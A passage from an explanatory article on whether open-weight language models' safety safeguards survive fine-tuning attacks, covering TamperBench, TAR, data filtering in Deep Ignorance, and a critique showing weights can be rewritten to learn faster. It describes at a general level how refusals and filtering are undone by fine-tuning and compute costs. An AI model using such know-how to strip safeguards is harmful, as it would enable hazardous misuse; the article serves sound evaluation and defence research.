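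Evaluators can also test more versions of a model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods, architecture or tools.

Even with adapters, exhaustive testing takes too much compute. *TamperBench* tried 40 settings for each of its 189 combinations of model and attack, or 7,560 trials. In another study, a long fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. Running every *TamperBench* trial for that long on two GPUs would take about 257,000 GPU-hours, or 29 years on a single GPU. Evaluators therefore have to choose between many short attacks and a few long ones.

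### What a report should state

A claim that a model's safeguards survived fine-tuning means little without details of how they were tested. Readers need to know whether the evaluators trained an adapter, updated every weight or altered activations while the model was running. They also need the compute budget, ideally in GPU-hours as well as training steps, because the amount of computation per step can vary widely. The report should state how many settings the evaluators tried, how they chose the one they reported, and how much the results varied between seeds.

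Evaluators should report a model's general ability before and after the attack, with margins of error, alongside the safety result. *TamperBench* measured general ability on 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, the permitted loss is 4.5 percentage points, but the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so whether an attack counts could depend on chance.

Evaluators should report refusal rates and answer quality separately. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models had higher harmfulness scores than their base versions. They refused about as often as the base versions but gave better answers, so someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that their refusals were easier to remove.

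A report can include all of this without giving attackers a guide. OpenAI, for example, described its training only in general terms and did not release the altered models. Evaluators could share exact settings with a few trusted reviewers.

### Can training make safeguards last?

In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR and claimed that progress on tamper resistance was tractable. Later tests were less encouraging. Besides the poor conversation scores that Che and colleagues measured, *TamperBench* found that a published TAR model lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by only 0.12. Before any attack, that model scored 18% on general knowledge, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. *TamperBench* also reported results for three models retrained with each of seven defences, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general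 ability.

The strongest evidence that safeguards can last comes from filtering hazardous material out of the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without texts about hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, over ten times as many as the best defences added after training. The filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't undo its effect either, although it quickly undid the unlearning methods used for comparison.

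The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole technical fields but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, so the success of *Deep Ignorance* is not evidence that refusals can be made to withstand fine-tuning.

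Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute even the result for knowledge. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Similarly, 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12, but adding 0.1 to the first factor raises the product by 0.4 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers, then fine-tuned the models on biology questions.

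| Model | Weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the gap on the training questions and about 60% of the gap on new ones. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look as resistant as the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. A model can therefore pass a fine-tuning test because of how its weights are written, so evaluators should test rewritten versions too. An adapter test may miss this effect if it leaves the rewritten weights frozen.

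Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but their experiment doesn't establish that. It used three seeds and 293 training steps, compared with 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and it sped up learning for the filtered model but not for the unfiltered one. A fairer test would find the fastest-learning version of each model and train both for much longer.

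Even if the 10,000-step result holds up, it may not be much of a barrier. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* is the one mentioned above that took 17 hours on two GPUs, so reaching 10,000 steps took at most 34 GPU-hours, which a skilled developer could easily afford. For this reason, Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance measured in steps can stop a determined attacker. They leave open whether finding suitable training data would be a greater obstacle than paying for the computation.
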